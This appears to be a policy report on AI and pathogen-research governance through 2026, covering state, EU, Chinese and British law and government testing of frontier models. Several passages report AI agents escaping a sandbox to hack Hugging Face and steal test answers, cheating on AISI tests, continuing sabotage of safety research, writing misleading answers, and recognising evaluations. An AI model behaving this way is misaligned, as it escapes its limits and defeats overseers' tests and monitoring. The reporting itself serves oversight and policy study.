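The most lasting result of the 22 years is a shared description of the danger. The National Academies listed the worrying experiments in 2004, the advisory board refined the list, and both the 2012 policy and the 2026 ban used a version of it. Officials who disagreed about almost everything else didn't have to start again. They made less progress on deciding how likely or severe an outcome must be before the rules apply, which was the point in dispute over the Wuhan experiments and still is.

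Government agencies also became better at routine review, mostly without public attention. GAO found that HHS agencies' procedures for assessing pathogen research were generally consistent with the principles in American biosafety guidance. Over the past decade, GAO had made 58 recommendations to federal departments on the safety and security of such research, and by December 2025 the departments had carried out all but nine. This is some of the best evidence for steady learning, but it covers pathogen research in general, and the unfinished recommendations include those on how HHS identifies the most dangerous proposals and who oversees private laboratories.

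Private research remains the largest gap, although anyone who possesses dangerous pathogens on a federal list must follow safety and security rules, whoever funds the work. Congress greatly strengthened those rules in 2002, within a year of the anthrax letters that killed five people. In 2021 HHS added some laboratory-made combinations of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the list. But the rules apply only to listed pathogens, and a scientist could start with one that isn't listed.

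The 2026 policy goes a little further by requiring universities that take federal money for life sciences to report privately funded experiments of this kind once a year. This rule would probably have brought the Boston study to officials' attention. The policy strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions without federal money to adopt similar procedures. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would take a new statute. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to restrict funding or create an independent review board, but in 2026 the government was still relying on its power over grants.

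The two decades also did not produce stable rules, because almost every step was a decision by the executive branch, which a later president could reverse without asking Congress. That flexibility had been useful for recombinant DNA. But experts still disagreed about gain-of-function research, and the pandemic had made the subject partisan. There, the same flexibility let a new administration discard a policy that universities had spent a year preparing to follow.

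The history only partly fits the hypothesis that capacity builds up over time and is put to use after a shock. As the hypothesis predicts, the policy adopted quickly in 2012 used a definition from 2007. But when accidents in 2014 led to a quick pause, nobody had a policy ready to replace it, and working one out took three years. In 2025 a new government set aside work that was ready for use, which shows that preparation can be lost just when politicians are most interested in the subject.

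Another quiet year before 2011 would probably have achieved little, since the government already had the board's proposal and wasn't using it. Another year after May 2024 might have achieved more, because universities and agencies would have had working procedures. A new president could still have replaced those procedures, but officials would have had some experience of what worked.

### How much applies to AI?

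The American government could stop gain-of-function experiments by writing to the researchers it funded. Private investors and customers fund frontier AI, so a similar letter to an AI company would have little force unless a law or contract supported it. Privately funded work was the exception in pathogen research, yet officials still failed to bring it fully under control in two decades. In this respect, the pathogen history probably makes governing AI look easier than it is.

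The difficulty of writing definitions seems more likely to carry over to AI. AI developers can't be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, just as virologists can't be sure before an experiment whether a virus will become more transmissible. Any rule based on dangerous results therefore has to say how much suspicion is enough for it to apply. AI regulators do have the advantage of being able to require tests between training and release, because many of the harms from an AI model depend on people getting access to it, whereas a dangerous virus is a hazard as soon as it exists. That advantage shrinks if someone steals the model or the company uses it internally.

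AI also gets more regular public attention than gain-of-function research did. Few people thought about ferret experiments between scandals, which made it easy for officials not to act on the advisory board's proposal. Many people use AI every day, and they may press for rules without waiting for an accident. But companies with far more money than virology laboratories will also lobby, so the attention won't necessarily produce better rules.

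Gain-of-function research and AI already overlap. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once somebody plans to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in the computational work, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

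## What did AI lawmaking produce between 2023 and 2026?

Governments had few rules on general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they adopted many in the next four years. A rule helps prepare governments for advanced AI only if it covers frontier models, developers have to obey it, and officials enforce it. By December 2026, few rules met all three conditions.

### A federal order that lasted fifteen months

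President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part bound companies. The government used a 1950 law on defence production to require reports from anyone training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a level no known model had reached. Developers had to describe their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results.

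The Commerce Department began demanding these reports in January 2024, only about three months after the order. It could collect information but couldn't stop a release. In September 2024 it proposed a lasting rule that would require quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It recommended more than 90 steps for federal agencies, including testing frontier models for national security risks, but placed no duties on developers. By then, the administration and its allies in Congress were more concerned with stopping state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that month to drop the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome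 national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. He can have the government sue a state or withhold money from it, and either threat may discourage legislators. At the end of March 2026 there was still no federal statute on frontier models, and the one federal rule that had bound their developers was gone. (Federal policy changed again from April, after a jump in AI capability.)

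The order could be issued and revoked quickly because neither step needed a vote in Congress. Presidents could also set and reverse policy on gain-of-function research without one. Companies that built up their reporting in 2024 were free to stop a year later. Another uneventful year under the order would have brought the government more reports without strengthening its legal right to receive them.

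### California's second attempt

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill's main duties would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep a way to shut them down, and hire outside auditors every year. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it that September.

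Newsom found the bill too burdensome for developers, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), and then asked a group of experts for advice. He signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the country. It took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two years after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

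SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and issue a report on each model they release. According to Latham & Watkins, the plan must also cover how they protect unreleased models and govern their own use of them. But the bill sets no particular standard for these documents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks, so a company with a weak plan can comply if it describes the plan honestly and follows it.

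Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to McGuireWoods (2025), only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

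### The incident that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, California saw how SB 53 worked in an emergency. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were responsible.

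An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The law defines four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) think the attack may have met some of these conditions but probably not all of them.

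Critics object that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or how much the danger has grown, until they have the details that a report is supposed to provide. Even a mandatory report would have told officials little, because California's reporting law requires little more than the date and a short summary. The state therefore learned of a serious incident from the companies' public statements, even though the law was in force.

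Enforcement has also been slow to start. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this and said the wording of its safety plan had been ambiguous (Nolan, 2026). In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

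Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have brought state policy forward by about two years. Wiener was running for Congress when he said so and had an interest in proving his critics wrong. But the two-year estimate is plausible for audits, because SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026 and California still did not require them in December 2026. It is much less certain that an auditor would have noticed the flaw in OpenAI's test environment.

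The attack changed the debate in California. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a public register of AI auditors. In November his administration went much further, recommending state safety standards, mandatory outside testing, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Several of these proposals resemble what Newsom vetoed in 2024, and none is law yet.

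*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules and calls it a critical first step. That is a fair description of the law's purpose, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year. But the law missed one of the most informative incidents so far, so in this case the evidence for improving it came from elsewhere.

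### New York and Illinois copy the model

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

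The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's law. It applies to developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeated one. Unlike California's law, the amended act creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York may be able to correct some weaknesses without passing another statute. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nineteen months after the legislature first passed it.

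Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point in all three states, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Copying another state's law saves legislators time and gives companies one set of duties to learn, but it also spreads mistakes. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might go unreported in each.

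### The European Union's 64 months

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI by use, banning a few uses and placing duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, policing and credit scoring. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which people can put to thousands of uses that the developers never chose.

| Stage | Date | Months since previous stage | Months since proposal |
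|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the act | April 2021 | | 0 |
| Parliament votes to add duties for general-purpose models | June 2023 | 26 | 26 |
| Negotiators agree on the main terms | December 2023 | 6 | 32 |
| The act enters into force | August 2024 | 8 | 40 |
| Duties on general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 12 | 52 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 12 | 64 |
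| Duties on most high-risk uses begin | December 2027 | 16 | 80 |
| Duties on AI in regulated products begin | August 2028 | 8 | 88 |

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. In November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, but negotiators kept binding duties in the December agreement. All developers of these models have to document them. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce dangers such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control.

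Counting from the agreement of December 2023, the Commission had to wait 32 months for the power to enforce these duties, as long as the negotiations before the agreement had taken. At the doubling rate McGuire cites, the leading models become 256 times as capable in that time. The Commission spent part of the wait usefully, setting up its AI Office and working with companies and outside experts on a code of practice. The last twelve months were a deliberate grace period in which the duties applied but the Commission could not punish developers for ignoring them.

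One large benefit of slowness was that legislators could still add duties for frontier models to the unfinished bill in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. If the EU had finished the act in 2022, it would have had to reopen the law to add them. The extra time improved the law, as it did with embryo research in Britain, but only because ChatGPT came before the vote. Surprises after a vote are harder to deal with, and the Centre for Future Generations points out that several subjects remain outside the act, including defence and the disruption of labour markets.

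### Postponed duties, new powers

The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, and the amendment was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later, less than a week before the duties were due to start. It delayed them by sixteen months for most high-risk uses and by twelve months for AI in regulated products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the stated reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

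The EU took eight months to postpone duties that it had taken more than three years to adopt. A regulator can't sensibly enforce a duty that nobody has defined, so the postponement is less alarming than it sounds. But it suggests that legislators had underestimated how long the technical work would take.

The delay didn't apply to frontier models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the delay for a general pause. The EU's 2026 amendment was therefore partly a retreat from AI regulation and partly an advance.

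On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained stronger powers over frontier models than any other regulator discussed here outside China. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

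The powers took effect about two weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes the complaint and notes that by March only eight of the 27 member states had reported the national contact points due the previous August. These delays matter less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly, than for high-risk uses, where national authorities handle much of the enforcement.

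The AI Office started quickly, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, the press had reported that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because agents from both companies had broken into other firms' systems. Lawyers disputed how far the act reached (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty is that the act covers models on the European market, but one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released anywhere.

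Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December and could open formal proceedings before the end of the month. The law binds developers and covers frontier models, and officials have begun to use it. It is still unknown whether they will impose a penalty that changes a large developer's behaviour.

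### China's faster rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, makes rules much faster. It published a regulation on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated text, images and sound, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023 it released draft measures on generative AI, and the final version took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft and less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

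The 2023 measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before it launches. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered, so officials were applying the rule. Later measures have mostly covered narrower subjects. Since September 2025, for example, companies have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

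*"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) treats the deep synthesis regulation as an example of acting too early, because ChatGPT made it inadequate within days and even its vocabulary went out of use. This is a little harsh, since the regulation already required companies to label synthetic content, an idea the regulator carried into the 2023 measures and developed further in 2025. An early rule that officials can replace in months also does less damage than one that takes years to amend.

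China's regulator moved quickly partly because it can issue measures without a vote in the legislature. China has been slower with a general AI law, which the government included in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left out of the plan for 2025. The rules it issued quickly were also narrow. Much of the security assessment checks whether a chatbot produces politically forbidden content, and the 2023 measures exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the Chinese public. A company could therefore develop a very dangerous model in its own data centre without having to register it under the measures. A government guide from September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, but companies don't have to follow it.

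### Britain's missing bill

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published five principles for AI, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them, having decided against a new AI law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won, and in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, it cautiously repeated the intention but named no bill.

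Ministers then postponed the bill several times. They wanted to stay close to the new American administration, and a long dispute over AI companies' use of copyrighted work took up much of Parliament's attention to AI. By the end of 2025 the government had still not published a bill. Britain had a well-funded institute testing frontier models, but developers gave it access voluntarily.

Of these cases, Britain's least supports the view that readiness simply grows with time. The government had made a public promise and had a large majority, expert staff and eighteen months without an AI disaster, but it produced no legal authority. The staff would be useful if a shock created demand for legislation, but officials would still have to write and pass the law.

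### Why counting bills misleads

The number of AI bills in American state legislatures grew each year from 2023 to 2025, but at the end of 2024 no state had a law on frontier models. The software trade group BSA counted 191 AI bills in 2023. In 2024 there were nearly 700, according to Neuillé, and in 2025 more than 1,000.

Most bills never become law, and many that do don't address advanced AI. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) summarise a session in which the legislature passed bills covering employers, advertisers, health care providers, online platforms and lawyers, among others. One would forbid employers to dismiss a worker based solely on an automated decision. It may help workers, but it wouldn't help officials decide whether a new model is safe to release.

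A count of AI laws also includes laws that weaken or delay others. New York passed one statute to create the RAISE Act and another that cut its penalties by 90%, and both would count as progress in a simple tally. So would the EU regulation that postponed its high-risk duties. The same proposal can also be counted more than once. In Britain, Lord Holmes introduced a bill in 2023 to create an AI authority, lost it when Parliament closed for the election, and introduced it again in 2025.

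A rising number of bills shows that legislators are paying attention, and in Kingdon's account the drafts may be useful later. SB 1047 failed, but SB 53 grew out of it, and New York and Illinois then borrowed from SB 53. This is a reason to read the bills and follow what happens to them, though that takes much longer than counting them.

### Did 2025 end with more power than 2023?

Between 2023 and 2026, the main advances in binding rules were China's 2023 measures, the EU's duties for general-purpose models and the three state laws. The EU delayed its high-risk duties, and Britain delayed its AI bill. Trump revoked the reporting order, and Newsom vetoed a California bill. The RAISE Act was partly an advance, a setback and a delay, since New York enacted it, weakened it and gave companies until 2027 to prepare.

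The table compares what was in place on the last day of 2023 and the last day of 2025.

| Place | End of 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Reporting order signed, first reports due within weeks | Order revoked |
| California | No frontier law | SB 53 signed, in effect the next day |
| New York | No frontier law | RAISE Act signed, in effect from 2027 |
| European Union | Main terms agreed, no law yet | Duties in effect, no enforcement until August 2026 |
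| China | Registration of public AI services | Registration of public AI services, labels on AI content |
| Britain | No binding rules | No binding rules |

After two years of intense public interest in AI, there was far more law on paper at the end of 2025. But outside China, none of these governments could yet penalise a developer for breaking a rule written specifically for frontier models. The American government could demand less information from developers than it could at the start of that year.

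California and the EU were better prepared for an AI incident in July 2026 than they had been a year earlier. SB 53 took effect in California in January 2026, and the EU's enforcement powers followed in August. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2025, neither California nor the European Commission would have had a frontier AI law to enforce. By July 2026, California had one, though its reporting duty was badly drafted, and the Commission was days away from being able to demand answers.

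The governments that moved closer to having usable powers that year did so mostly because of decisions they had already taken. Legislators had written start dates into the statutes, so no one had to win another political fight when those dates arrived. Britain had no such statute and came no closer to having usable powers. Statutory dates can still be changed, as the EU's high-risk duties show, but that requires a majority, whereas a single signature ended the American reporting order.

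## How long does it take a government to learn to test AI models?

In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models, but that power is useful only if officials know how to test them. The British and American governments began building testing teams in 2023, and each published its first evaluation of a frontier model about 13 months later. By late 2026 Britain had one of the most respected testing teams in the world, while the American centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its results.

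### What a test requires

Testers often begin with a harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network. They give the model the tools an attacker would have, let it try many times and measure how often it succeeds. In some of these tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the model access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Officials want to know what the model could do for a criminal who got around the filters.

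Testers can easily miss rare behaviour. In July 2026 AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. If every run carried the same risk, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a more than 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A serious test therefore needs a lot of computing power, and staff who can read long records of what a model did and work out why.

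A government also needs a secure place to test models. AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July because unusual amounts of data were leaving its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour. The institute then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). About nine weeks after the incident, it could resume most of its testing.

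Test methods become less reliable as models improve. AISI has caught models trying to cheat in its capability tests, and a model that cheats can get a high score for a skill it doesn't have. In one case, the testers' setup error had made a cyber challenge impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating, but it may miss some attempts.

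People who can design tests for AI models could usually earn more at the companies that build the models. Governments also need those companies to share models before release. If a government first sees a model on the day it comes out, it can warn the public about a fault but can't get the fault fixed beforehand.

### Three bodies on one scale

The months in the table run from the first public announcement of each body. Britain's institute began as a taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Counting from its relaunch as an institute that November would make it look faster than it was.

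| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| First leader named | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| First published evaluation | 13 months | 13 months | None known |
| First pre-release test | 14 months at most | 12 months at most | None known |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | A very small team | More than 125 in all (2025) |
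| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Power to demand a model | None | None | After 30 months |

The British and American figures aren't independent. The American centre's first published evaluation, in November 2024, was a joint study with AISI of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI had already published results for five unnamed models that May and tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. It may have tested other models before release even earlier, since its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates its first evaluations of frontier systems to November 2023. AISI could start evaluating models in the month it launched because it took over the taskforce's staff.

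The staff figures are harder to compare. The AI Office employs lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as engineers, and also promotes AI research and business in Europe. Its head count is therefore a poor measure of how many people there could test a model.

Going by these dates, a government with money and cooperative developers can go from a decision to a published test in about a year. By comparison, OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to issue a workplace safety standard, and the EU's timeline from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its duties for frontier models is five years and four months. Ministers could set up a test team without a vote in the legislature, and nobody lost income when they did.

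### Money, hiring and sponsors

The American centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which is close to Bullock's estimate of a tenth. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so a lack of models to test doesn't explain the American centre's smaller budget.

Salaries explain less of the difference than one might expect. In 2025 AISI offered its most senior technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, roughly the same as the $195,000 or so at which ordinary American civil service pay was capped. Neither could match the pay at a leading AI company. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government. Some researchers will accept lower pay to work on an important problem with good colleagues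 and early access to new models, but they are less likely to if their team may not exist in a year. Staff at the American centre had reason to fear this in 2025, when the federal government was cutting its workforce.

The AI Office has a different handicap, because the Commission normally hires only EU citizens, and many people with experience at a leading laboratory are American, British, Indian or Chinese. The office has partly turned to contractors, and in 2025 it invited firms to bid for about €9 million of technical work on assessing the risks of frontier models. Contractors can start sooner than new officials, but they take much of what they learn with them when the contract ends.

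Britain's institute also had steadier political support. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made it a personal project, and the Labour government that followed kept it. Labour changed its purpose somewhat and replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Testers who had spent a year on weapons and hacking could continue that work.

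### Three years at the American centre

The American centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024. That August she signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for the institute to test their models before and after release. Kelly left in February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

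The new mandate put more weight on national security, foreign models and the interests of American companies. The technical work continued at first. In September 2025 the centre published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it could download and test without permission.

The leadership then became much less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November. By then the government had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

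The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It may have kept testing, as it signed further agreements with developers in May 2026, and it may be telling the White House things it doesn't tell the public. But outsiders have lost their main way of judging how well it does its job.

Control has been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move there to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being close to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. Both could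 happen, since an adviser the president trusts may have good reasons to avoid public disagreement.

Congress could make the centre harder to dismantle. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. A House committee approved the bill in June. A statute would prevent a president from abolishing the centre with a signature, as happened to Biden's reporting order, but it wouldn't prevent turnover like the loss of three directors in eighteen months.

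### Testing by invitation

When Britain set up its institute, ministers decided not to wait for a law. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a government witness told a committee that legislation took about a year on average and that the next models would arrive within six months. The witness also thought it obvious that every country would eventually have to legislate. Not waiting was a sensible way to start quickly, but three years later Britain still had no such law.

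In May 2024 a committee of MPs praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but said its lack of access to developers' future models was a major concern, Research Professional News reported. Access improved that year because the developers chose to give it.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cybersecurity and biology, without sending it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Jones (2026) says in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American organisations could vet the model. That summer the American government had banned exports of an earlier model in the same family and then restored access, so Anthropic may have had little freedom to share this one. Anthropic said it was working with the government to give foreign partners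 access. AISI tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, in the same week, and later received Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

AISI's staff were as skilled as before in the week Mythos 5.1 came out, but their skill was of no use to British ministers for that model. A government can lose all its technical capacity for a particular model overnight if that capacity depends on a foreign company, which in turn depends on a foreign government.

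In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee returned to the subject in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report finds that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their use.

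Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had already proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill in October, which would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith considers the discretion it would give officials very broad. The clause would be hard to enforce against an American company with no staff or customers in Britain, but most large developers have both. If Parliament passes it, Britain will have both a strong testing team and a right to see models, a combination that no government outside China clearly has today.

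The AI Office can now demand access to a model, but there is no public record of it testing one. A company that disagrees with the office's assessment will probably challenge it in court, where officials will have to defend their methods against the people who built the model.

### What the testers can do today

By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, and its work covered their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, that safety groups around the world use its test software, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Both are sympathetic to AISI, but the vulnerabilities are the most important evidence of technical capacity, because the testers found flaws that developers could then fix.

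Testers are better at measuring what a model can do than at establishing what it will do when nobody is checking. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests of the second kind "still nascent". These tests look for misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend or ignores limits they set. Getting a model to hack once is enough to show that it can, but a misalignment test has to predict how the model will behave in millions of conversations and tasks that the testers will never see.

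AISI can already find differences between models. It gave several Claude models unfinished work in which somebody had begun to sabotage safety research. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as an older model, Opus 4.6, and was much more likely to write misleading answers that didn't match its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either. But AISI warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios, and that the models may have noticed they were being tested.

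The institute is also falling behind on some problems it saw coming. In May 2026 it published a warning that AI agents could become harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible, such as whether a model writes out its reasoning. By December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

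### When the model suspects a test

In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Chinese news coverage of AISI's December report. This is the most awkward of AISI's findings because it concerns the tests themselves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the wider findings as a problem for oversight, since developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

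Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It makes tests less informative, since a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test can get the same result as a safe one.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it classifies as likely tests and in 10% of all other runs. If it classifies 36% of the government's runs as likely tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in 6.8% of their runs. If that share rises to 96%, they will see misbehaviour in only 1.4%, although the model is no safer. If it classifies only 20% of customers' ordinary tasks as likely tests, it will misbehave in 8.2% of their tasks, six times the rate in the government's latest tests.

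The testers could ignore every run in which the model mentions a test. To collect 100 runs without such a mention, they would need about 156 runs at the lower rate of suspicion and 2,500 at the higher one. Even then they couldn't be sure of the answer, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The 96% figure doesn't by itself show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in tests. A cautious model might consider the possibility of a test just as often during real work, in which case its good behaviour in tests would carry over. Considering the possibility also doesn't prove that a model can tell tests from real work. AISI built coding tasks so realistic that models from 2025 did little better than chance when asked to distinguish them from records of real use.

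Anthropic's own figures are lower because they measure something narrower. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators examining the model's internals linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how, or how much, this awareness changes behaviour. Nobody can correct the test results for this effect without that information, which a government relying on voluntary access is badly placed to demand.

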